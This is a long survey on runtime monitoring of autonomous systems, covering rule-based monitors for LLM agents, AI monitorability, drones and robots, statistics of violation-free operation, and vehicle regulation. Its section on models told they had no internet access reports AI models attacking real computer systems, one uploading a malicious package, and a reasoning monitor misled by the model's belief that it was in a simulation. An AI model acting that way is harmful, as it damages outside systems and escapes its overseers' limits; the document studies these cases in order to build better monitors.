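Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues then looked for approvals in τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer service conversations. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. Approval rules could be much more precise on conversations like these, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection.

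The first alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. An alarm at the call is early enough if the monitor can hold the call before it runs, whereas for a drone an alarm at the moment of the violation is usually too late.

### Simulated medical evacuations

An October 2026 study applied more demanding rules to an agent that plans military medical evacuations. The agent chooses landing zones, requests clearances and manages casualty records. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, gave it three spatial properties and four temporal ones:

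| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| S1 | A casualty record must not be in, or be able to reach, a network outside the permitted medical ones |
| S2 | A landing zone must keep a set distance from threats, unless terrain shields it |
| S3 | At least one copy of each record must remain on a medical network |
| T1 | An action that brings a record within a partner's reach needs an earlier release for that record and partner |
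| T2 | A launch needs recent clearance and launch authority, and must come within an hour of the report if the casualty is urgent |
| T3 | Deleting the last copy of a record needs earlier permission |
| T4 | An aircraft that crosses the front line under a medical marking must not carry non-medical materiel |

A third monitor examines text to determine which records contain personal details, whether a new summary still contains them, and what the cargo notes mention. T4 needs all three kinds of information because an aircraft breaks the rule only if it carries the marking, transports materiel and crosses the line.

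The researchers wrote 18 traces with 65 tool calls in total. Nine traces lead to a violation and nine comply. Each of the three monitors, used alone, let seven of the nine violations happen, and the best pair let three happen. All three together, set to also refuse doubtful cases, stopped all nine violations and refused none of the compliant traces. A monitor that checked each call without its history let six violations happen and refused three compliant traces.

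Stopping all nine cases would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 30%, so the researchers generated 400 variations with different distances, timings and networks. After one correction, the monitors again missed nothing and refused no compliant trace. Before the correction, the monitor had refused all 33 legitimate requests of one type because two parts of the software looked up the same release under different names. The 18 handwritten traces had not revealed this error.

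The researchers checked their temporal monitor by running the four temporal properties through MonPoly. The 18 traces contain 32 points in time at which relevant events occur, and both monitors reported violations at the same six. A third program, DejaVu, found five. The version they used does not support time limits, so it could not detect that a launch had missed the one-hour deadline.

This agreement is good evidence that the monitor evaluates its temporal formulas correctly. The spatial and text monitors had no such independent check, and the text monitor is only a list of keywords.

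Checking an event took 5.2 microseconds on average, and 99% of checks took no more than 13.3, excluding time spent on the language model and the network. Refusals affected the missions more than this delay did. In 400 simulated missions, a simple planner that did not take the rules into account broke them 77% of the time without the monitors and never with them. Deliveries of the casualty record fell from 100% to 85%, because no permitted facility was within reach in 60 missions. When a small language model did the planning, the monitors refused an average of 4.6 calls per mission even when nobody had tried to mislead the model.

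### Rule languages and their delays

Several teams have designed languages for writing such rules. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses the same language to check logs and to block calls during a run. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rules can also refer to the contents of a database. One of its rules for a shop lets an agent look up an order only if the agent has already identified the customer by email and the order exists and belongs to that customer.

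Agent-C adds each proposed call to the trace and asks a solver whether the result can still satisfy the rules. If not, the model has to write a different call. The researchers compared it with *AgentSpec* (2025), an earlier rule language, and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether the agent follows a policy written in English. The agent in this comparison was the open model Qwen3-32B:

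| Safeguard | Shop tasks that complied with policy | Shop tasks completed in compliance | Average time per task, shop and airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 480 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 409 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 494 s |
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 333 s |

The 100% result is expected, since Agent-C lets only compliant calls through, and it is meaningful only if the researchers translated the shop's policy correctly. More surprisingly, the agent also completed about twice as many tasks as it did without a safeguard. When a call fails the check, Agent-C guides the model towards one that passes, so a rejected call need not end the task.

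Agent-C also helped more capable models. In 17 shop tasks where the customer pushed for something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in 2025, followed the rules in only four without Agent-C and in all 17 with it.

The delays in these studies range from microseconds to minutes:

| What the researchers measured | Delay |
|---|---|
| All three monitors in the evacuation study | 5.2 µs per event |
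| Eight monitors that answer at once, in Ferrando's framework | 0.87 ms more per tool call |
| Agent-C with Qwen3-32B | 147 s more per task |

The last figure probably includes time the model spent writing replacement calls. *VIGIL* (2026), which enforces the written instructions that come with an agent's skills, adds 4.38 seconds per trace, 92.5% of which is spent on a single call to a language model. Ordinary shell commands by coding agents take 4 to 6 seconds on average, so the delay is tolerable there. With *AgentSpec*, the delay also depends on the response, since stopping the agent takes almost no time but asking the user means waiting for an answer.

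### Judgements of meaning

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues also ran their approval rules on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, along with 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involve privacy leaks, misinformation or bad advice, where the content is harmful but the order of events looks normal.

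Simple programs can check some content. Ferrando combined a temporal monitor with a second one that checked where a report was going and whether it contained a particular secret marker. Six of the 34 test requests were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two of these through, but together they blocked all six without blocking any safe requests. Ferrando designed the requests around the two monitors, so the result shows that each can catch unsafe requests the other misses, but it does not estimate a detection rate.

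For less predictable content, developers use another model as a judge. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as common. The judge reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down before acting), or both. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring for the company's internal use of its models. Probes of a model's internal activity come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response.

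A judge can apply a policy that nobody has turned into a formula, but it offers no guarantee. In one of the shop tasks, DynaGuard let the agent disclose order details to a customer it had not identified. Agent-C's rule prevents this, because the trace shows whether the agent identified the customer. It therefore makes sense to use event rules wherever the events are enough to check compliance, and to keep the judge for the rest. Operators also need to measure the judge's false alarms on ordinary work, for the same reasons as with a drone.

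The spread of such judges has given "monitorability" a second meaning. In the formal sense used earlier, a property is monitorable if a final verdict always remains possible. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) instead uses the word for the degree to which people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

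The rule "no payment before approval" is monitorable in the formal sense, because a single payment without approval proves a violation. An agent whose payments never reach the log would still be hard to monitor in the institute's broader sense. Monitorability in that sense can also change from one model to the next. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

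### Models that were told they had no internet access

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems. It had already disclosed three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target as part of a security exercise. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

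The models therefore started with a false description of their context. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real.

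Anthropic first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Three event rules would have applied, provided the monitor received the network traffic:

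| Rule | Where it would have applied |
|---|---|
| No connection to a public internet address | All four incidents, from the first outside connection |
| Connect only to systems on the exercise's list of targets | All four, including the real company with the matching name |
| No publication of software without approval | The package uploaded by Mythos 5 |

The first rule is an assumption monitor, since the exercise was designed for an isolated network. It doesn't depend on whether the model has identified its surroundings correctly. The second rule needs a list of the systems in the exercise, which somebody would have to write because none of the instructions identified them.

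Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had examined in depth. Its new live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to the same mistake the model had made, that the systems were simulated. A flight computer and its monitor can similarly both accept a false altitude.

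To look for further cases, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. It first checked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged, or about 2%. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This simple check of events reduced the number of transcripts Claude had to review by 98%, but it would have missed any incident that left none of those signs.

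A rule against internet connections does not help when the agent is supposed to have internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it access, so a monitor would have needed a list of permitted systems or actions.

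## Judging what monitored runs certify in contexts not seen in design

Suppose a delivery drone flies over a street festival its engineers hadn't anticipated, and the monitor reports that the drone stayed inside its permitted area for the whole flight. The proofs and tests from before release may not apply, because the design conditions did not include smoke, a steel stage or a dense crowd. The monitor calculated its verdict from recorded positions and a boundary, without needing a model of festivals, so the verdict is still good evidence about this flight, though it is much weaker evidence about the next one.

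### Why a verdict can hold in a context nobody foresaw

A proof made during design relies on a model of the surroundings, E, so it doesn't cover runs in which the real surroundings do something E excludes.

A monitor supports a different argument, which applies to a finished run:

1. The monitor is correct, so for any trace it reports "satisfied" only if that trace satisfies φ.
2. The signals are true, meaning that the recorded values are close enough to what happened for the real behaviour to satisfy φ whenever the trace does.
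3. The property is right, because in this context people do want the system to satisfy φ.
4. The run has ended, and the monitor's final verdict is "satisfied".
5. Therefore the system did what people wanted in this respect, whether or not anyone foresaw the context.

None of these steps uses the model E. The monitor's correctness doesn't depend on the context either, because a proof like the one for NASA's Copilot monitors covers every possible sequence of inputs. But the second and third steps do depend on the context. The steel stage may reflect satellite signals and shift the measured position by several metres. The crowd may make it wrong to fly there at all, even inside the permitted area.

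With monitoring, engineers therefore need to know only whether a few sensors work in an unfamiliar place and whether the rule still makes sense there, not everything that could influence the drone. A wide margin makes the second judgement easier to defend because it leaves room for measurement error.

"Certify" also has a legal meaning. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, describe certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with regulations. They call this a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A certified system is not guaranteed to be safe; the regulator has accepted the risk of using it. A monitor's verdict on one flight can be evidence in such a decision, but regulators mostly want to know about future flights. Three different claims are possible:

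| Claim | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| This run satisfied the property | A correct monitor, true signals and a final verdict | Faulty or missing signals |
| Future runs will satisfy it, because a fallback enforces it | A proof that the monitor and fallback maintain the property under stated assumptions | Contexts that break those assumptions |
| Future runs will probably satisfy it | Many monitored hours in a similar mix of contexts | Rare or new contexts, and changes to the system |

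The claim about a finished run is the easiest to support and has practical uses. For example, an operator can show a landowner that last night's flight avoided a closed zone. But this claim offers no protection to the people below the next flight.

### Guaranteeing future runs under weaker assumptions

One assumption is weaker than another if it holds wherever the other does and in further contexts too. For example, "no obstacle moves faster than 1.4 metres per second" is weaker than "no obstacle moves faster than 0.2 metres per second". Suppose engineers have proved that a robot is safe under a strong assumption A. They can add a monitor that detects when A fails and a fallback that then takes over, and try to prove that the combination is safe under a weaker assumption W. If they succeed, the guarantee covers every context in which W holds, including those the engineers did not foresee.

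The simulated service robot of Aniculaesei and colleagues stayed safe with its assumption monitor in some surroundings that its proof did not cover. How far the monitor extends safety beyond the proof depends on the reaction radius, the distance within which the robot responds to a fast obstacle.

Their braking formula can be rearranged to estimate the effect. For a robot with speed v, braking time t and buffer b, a reaction radius R is enough for obstacles with speeds up to:

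(R − b) / t − v

With the earlier example of a robot that drives at 0.5 m/s, brakes in 2 seconds and has a buffer of 0.1 metres, this gives:

| Reaction radius | Highest obstacle speed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 2.5 m | 0.7 m/s |
| 3.9 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 5.0 m | 1.95 m/s |

At 1.5 metres, the monitor adds nothing to the original assumption of 0.2 m/s. At 3.9 metres, the robot can also cope with people who approach at walking pace, if its sensors can measure their speed from that distance.

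However, the calculation assumes that a fast obstacle is already fast when it enters the radius. Somebody who stands 2 metres from the robot and then strides towards it gives no warning at 3.9 metres. This could happen in the scenario that Aniculaesei and colleagues describe, where the obstacle can change its speed at random. W must therefore also exclude sudden acceleration near the robot. The researchers showed that the extension can work by counting collisions in a simulator, but they did not prove safety for the wider range.

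Passive safety is also a weak property, because a runner can still trip over a robot that has stopped. A stricter version, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid the collision themselves. A robot that brakes in a narrow corridor could satisfy passive safety but violate passive friendly safety.

The delivery drone's geofence guarantee, calculated earlier, assumes limits on speed, acceleration, wind and position error. None of these limits refers to what is on the ground, so the guarantee could apply in a city that the drone has never visited. This is the strongest of the three claims for an unfamiliar context, but somebody has to show that the limits hold there. If gusts between tall buildings exceed the assumed tailwind, the drone may cross the boundary even though the monitor and the fallback work as designed.

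### How many hours without a violation are enough

Where engineers have no such proof, they can count hours. Suppose violations occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then:

P(no violations) = e^(−λn)

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, engineers set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

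After n hours without a violation, an assessor can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 3/n per hour. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no violations in that time would be less than 5%.

Showing fewer than one accident per million hours, the requirement that Leahy and colleagues give as an example, takes 3 million hours without an accident, or 342 years for a single drone that never lands. For catastrophic failures in aviation, Fisher and colleagues give a typical limit of one per billion flight hours. The last column shows how long a fleet of 1,000 drones would need if each flew 8 hours a day:

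| Rate to be shown | Hours without a violation | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | Less than a day |
| 1 per million hours | 3 million | 375 days |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | About 1,027 years |

One violation in n hours raises the limit to about 4.74/n, so the fleet would need 4.74 million hours to show a rate of at most one violation per million hours. If the monitor detects only half of all violations, the limit for a clean record rises to 6/n. Engineers also have to know what share the monitor detects, and that share may be lower in fog or among tall buildings than it was on the test field.

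The monitor in the earlier example raised 0.36 false alarms an hour, or 1.08 million over 3 million hours. Until somebody has checked those alarms, the operator can't say that the fleet had no violations.

#### The hours count only for the contexts they contain

Suppose the fleet completes its 3 million hours and spends 1% of them in snow. Those 30,000 hours show only that the rate in snow is at most one violation per 10,000 hours. If the operator then moves the drones, unchanged, to a town where it snows half the time, the data are compatible with one violation per 20,000 hours there, which is 50 times the target.

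The drones could have any failure rate in a context that is missing from the record. The same calculation can at least put an upper bound on how often they meet such a context. If they met no cranes on their routes in 3 million flight hours, we can be 95% confident that they meet cranes at most once in a million hours. This bound holds only while the city stays as it was. A building boom could make cranes common within a few months, and the record contains no evidence of what the drones do when they meet one.

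Hours may also be less independent than the formula assumes. A thousand drones flying with the same software in the same week can all have the same undiscovered fault. If the fault appears only when the clocks change in autumn, summer flights won't reveal it, however many hours they add.

Software updates reduce the usable record further. If the manufacturer changes the software every 60 days, the fleet collects 480,000 hours with each version, enough to show a rate of at most one violation per 160,000 hours. To combine hours from several versions, engineers need an argument that the changes did not affect the property.

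#### Dividing the requirement into parts

Engineers rarely try to show a very low accident rate directly. As Leahy and colleagues explain, they usually derive reliability requirements for the sensors, actuators and control system that together achieve the overall rate. The same approach can use statistics about a fallback to bound the accident rate. Suppose an accident can happen only if the fallback has to take over and fails. If it has to take over at most once in 1,000 hours and fails at most once in 1,000 takeovers, the accident rate is at most one per million hours.

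By the same reasoning, about 3,000 successful takeovers in a row show with 95% confidence that at most one in 1,000 fails. Collecting that many in service would take 3 million hours, so dividing the requirement would save no time. But on a test bench, engineers can trigger a takeover every 30 seconds and finish in 25 hours.

The saving is real only if the bench reproduces the takeovers that happen in service. Jäger and colleagues recorded 4,000 simulated runs of their delivery robot without a violation, which would suggest a failure rate below one in 1,000. Yet the real robot, with the same setting, broke its rule 27 times in 48 takeovers. Leahy and colleagues expect this way of dividing requirements to change, because future autonomous systems will use new forms of reasoning to interpret sensor data, plan and act. They also call for research on how to verify that the derived requirements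 are correct and complete.

### When the property itself is wrong

The most serious objection is to the argument's third step. A property that expressed people's intentions well in the design conditions may not do so elsewhere, but the monitor will keep checking it.

Sometimes the property is too strict. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that briefly drives on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. A monitor for the rule "stay on your side" would report a violation, although most people would approve of the manoeuvre. If an enforcer had blocked the steering command to uphold the rule, the car would have crashed.

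The reasons for an action may matter too. A car can exceed the speed limit because it has the wrong limit stored, or because speeding is the best way to avoid an accident. The measured speed could be the same in both cases, so Fisher and colleagues argue that certifiers sometimes have to consider why a system acted as well as what it did. For that, the trace would have to include the limit the car was using and the danger it had detected. Even a complete trace would not settle what the car should have done. Fisher and colleagues note that, when they wrote, German law did not permit speeding even in life-threatening situations, on the grounds that nobody may endanger one person to save another.

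In other cases the property is too lenient, as the area rule would have been at Tolleson.

A new context can also change what a signal means. Suppose a drone at the street festival comes down on the canvas roof of a market stall. Two independent sensors register contact, so the motor rule allows the flight computer to stop the motors, and the drone slides off the roof onto a customer. The monitor and sensors worked, but the engineers had assumed that any surface a drone touches from above will support it.

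This objection defeats the inference from "the run satisfied φ" to "the system behaved as intended". It is still true that the run satisfied φ, and knowing this can be useful. Operators should therefore report the exact property with the verdict, for example "stayed inside the boundary published on 3 May" instead of "flew safely".

Engineers can also reduce the damage. They can write exceptions into the rule:

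G (wrong_side → crash_ahead)

This version lets the car cross to the wrong side only while it detects an imminent crash. It covers only exceptions that somebody has thought of, and it makes the monitor depend on the car's ability to recognise an imminent crash. Outcome rules usually need fewer exceptions.

If engineers discover that a rule was wrong, they can correct it and use the logs to recheck all the old flights. After the Tolleson collisions, they could have searched earlier logs for flights that passed too close to an obstacle, provided the drones had recorded those distances. This is a good reason to log more signals than the current rules need.

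None of this establishes what the right property is in a place engineers know nothing about. Leahy and colleagues describe the worst case, in which neither the designer nor the system has more than a minimal representation of the surroundings. People would still hope for a "correct" decision, but Leahy and colleagues consider defining "correct" in that situation a challenge in itself.

### Keeping the safety argument up to date

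Verdicts from service are most useful when they inform the argument for letting the system operate. Current certification usually assumes that a system will meet a finite set of hazards, which engineers can identify beforehand and which won't change during the system's life. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher and colleagues doubt that these assumptions hold for complex autonomous systems. They propose *self-certification*, in which the system continually assesses whether it is still within the bounds under which a regulator certified it.

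The name promises more than the method does. The system does not issue itself a new certificate. It detects that it has left the certified bounds, or is about to, and takes steps to keep the problem from getting worse. For this it needs two descriptions:

- The *self model* lists the system's parts and how each should behave. If a sensor should deliver 20 readings a second and delivers 10, the system can conclude that the sensor is faulty, tell the operator, and rely on other sensors.
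- The *safety model* contains the assumptions, expectations and safeguards from the safety case, in a form the system can check against its present situation.

Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a sensor that delivers wrong values at the right rate is harder to detect. A more basic limit is that the safety model comes from the safety case. If the case does not include "no cranes above the flight path", the system has no such bound to check and may still certify itself. Self-certification is therefore a broad kind of assumption monitoring, and works best for changes that somebody expected in general terms, such as wear, weather and faulty parts.

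Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem (2022), in *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, address hazards that designers did not anticipate. They doubt that designers can list every uncertainty or quantify them all soundly. They propose that the system recognise at run time when it may be exposed to an unknown hazard and react at once, and that the manufacturer then start to redesign and update it. The redesign matters as much as the reaction, because a drone that lands whenever it sees something unfamiliar will keep landing at every festival until someone extends its design conditions.

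#### Arguments that change with the evidence

An assurance case normally describes a system at the time of approval. Leahy and colleagues point to "dynamic assurance cases" as a step towards systems that can reason about their own verification. Such a case links requirements and other information about the system to material that may change after deployment. If a drone's braking gets weaker, for example, a program could follow the links from the braking measurement to every claim that relies on it.

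Leahy and colleagues also consider a more ambitious system that updates its own verification by running further tests or simulations. For example, a drone that measures an unusually strong wind could simulate braking in that wind before flying on. Someone would then have to verify the component that performs this verification. The simulations would also depend on a model, which would reintroduce the difficulty that monitoring had avoided.

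Until such systems exist, people have to do most of this work. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set out a process for what happens after a monitor produces *counter-evidence*, meaning an observation that could defeat a claim in the safety case. Suppose the camera on a self-driving car drifts out of calibration faster than the design assumed:

1. Engineers identify every part of the safety case that the drift could affect, including all functions that use the camera.
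2. They look for a rebuttal. Frequent automatic recalibration might solve the problem, or the functions might tolerate the drift.
3. If they find no rebuttal, they restrict the car. They could lower its top speed, keep it out of certain surroundings or, in an extreme case, withdraw the whole fleet.
4. They record the restriction in the safety case until they have fixed the problem.

Counter-evidence can come from repairs as well as from driving. If a workshop replaces a sensor or a processor, the vehicle may no longer match the one tested, so the test results may not apply to it. Somebody also has to gather information about these repairs, which may be spread among fleet owners, independent garages, the manufacturer and private owners in several countries.

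Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow engineers to dismiss a violation that occurred only once, under unusual conditions that are unlikely to return. That may be reasonable for a freak hailstorm, but this rebuttal deserves caution because an autonomous system in varied surroundings often meets unusual conditions, even if each one is rare. Engineers who dismiss such violations one by one could overlook the system's main weakness, which a running count of dismissed cases would reveal.

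So far, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy have illustrated the process with a simplified example. They plan to observe how effective the resulting monitors are in operation.

#### Indicators that give earlier warning

Accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a claim in the safety case still holds. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurable quantity that operators track to check such claims. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy cite UL 4600, Underwriters Laboratories' safety standard for autonomous products, as a source of the idea. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count events that tend to come before them, such as near misses.

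An October 2026 European Commission paper (summarised by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) tested leading indicators on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. These indicators included the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision, which is the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 3 seconds.

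The test measured how well each indicator separates crashes from normal driving. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832.

These results are useful, but neither indicator can substitute for crashes. Even the better indicator makes the normal drive look more dangerous in roughly one comparison in eight. Normal driving is also far more common than crashing, so most alarms from either indicator would come from harmless drives. The records come from human drivers, and an automated car may follow others closely without the same risk because it reacts faster. It may also keep a safe distance from every vehicle yet fail to recognise a fallen tree. An operator would have to check that the indicator still predicts harm in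 a new context.

### What regulators require after release

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulation adopted common rules for automated driving systems. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must continuously monitor and report the systems' performance, so that others can assess it on real roads. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life.

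The rules come in two texts because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a common basis that each country can adopt through its own legal process. Draft UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations notified the countries concerned on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

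A law firm's summary of the global regulation in draft, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), lists what a manufacturer must do:

- define the operational design domain, including roads, weather, lighting and other traffic
- submit a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- monitor the system in service, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities
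- use the findings to refine the list of hazards
- equip the vehicle with protected data storage that authorities can read in a standard format

An investigator can check a property of a finished run only if the vehicle recorded the signals needed for the check. Protecting the stored data against manipulation also supports the second step of the argument about finished runs, that the signals are true, although it can't correct a wrong sensor reading.

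The draft sets no numerical limits on performance. It requires, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". A monitor can detect a collision from a sudden deceleration, but deciding what caused the collision takes an investigation. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the texts rely on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits systems that will meet situations nobody can test in advance, but it depends heavily on how well the authorities can judge a manufacturer's argument.

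Operation outside the design domain has been one of the harder topics to settle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a status report on the official guidance, listed two topics as unfinished: examples and metrics for vehicles that operate outside their domain, and ways to turn in-service data into new test scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a guidance document dated 13 November 2026 covers monitoring after deployment. Japan has also asked for discussion of systems in which one AI model performs the entire driving task. Their decisions are hard to reproduce and the cause of an accident is hard to trace, which would make occurrences harder to investigate.

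The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines in-service monitoring as collecting data from the manufacturer and other sources as evidence of safety in the field. Under the original text, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the design domain.

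If human drivers in a comparable shuttle service caused one injury in 500,000 hours, an automated fleet would need to run for 1.5 million hours without an injury to show with 95% confidence that its injury rate is no higher. This comparison with human drivers applies only within the design domain. It sets no standard for a shuttle outside that domain, which is supposed to stop safely or hand over control.

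For flights too risky for the simplest category, European drone operators commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). They describe the planned operation and rate its danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. The requirements become stricter as the risk rises, and they include keeping the drone inside its planned airspace. Geofence verdicts from past flights are relevant evidence for that requirement. However, an operator who assessed flights over farmland could not reuse the assessment for a festival, even if the drone had never left its boundary, because more people would be below.

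In the United States, manufacturers declare their own vehicles compliant with federal standards, and no federal regulation is specific to automated driving. Sidley expects that the country will almost certainly not turn the UN text into national law. The road safety agency NHTSA collects reports of incidents involving automated vehicles. In 2026 it asked for approval to continue for three more years, with fewer requirements and a closer focus on safety-critical information.

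NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until at least 31 July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, data monitoring and continuous safety monitoring among the possible chapters. Incident reports alone would be a poor basis for the statistical claim, because they cover only the violations. To calculate a rate, analysts also need the total hours driven and the conditions during those hours.
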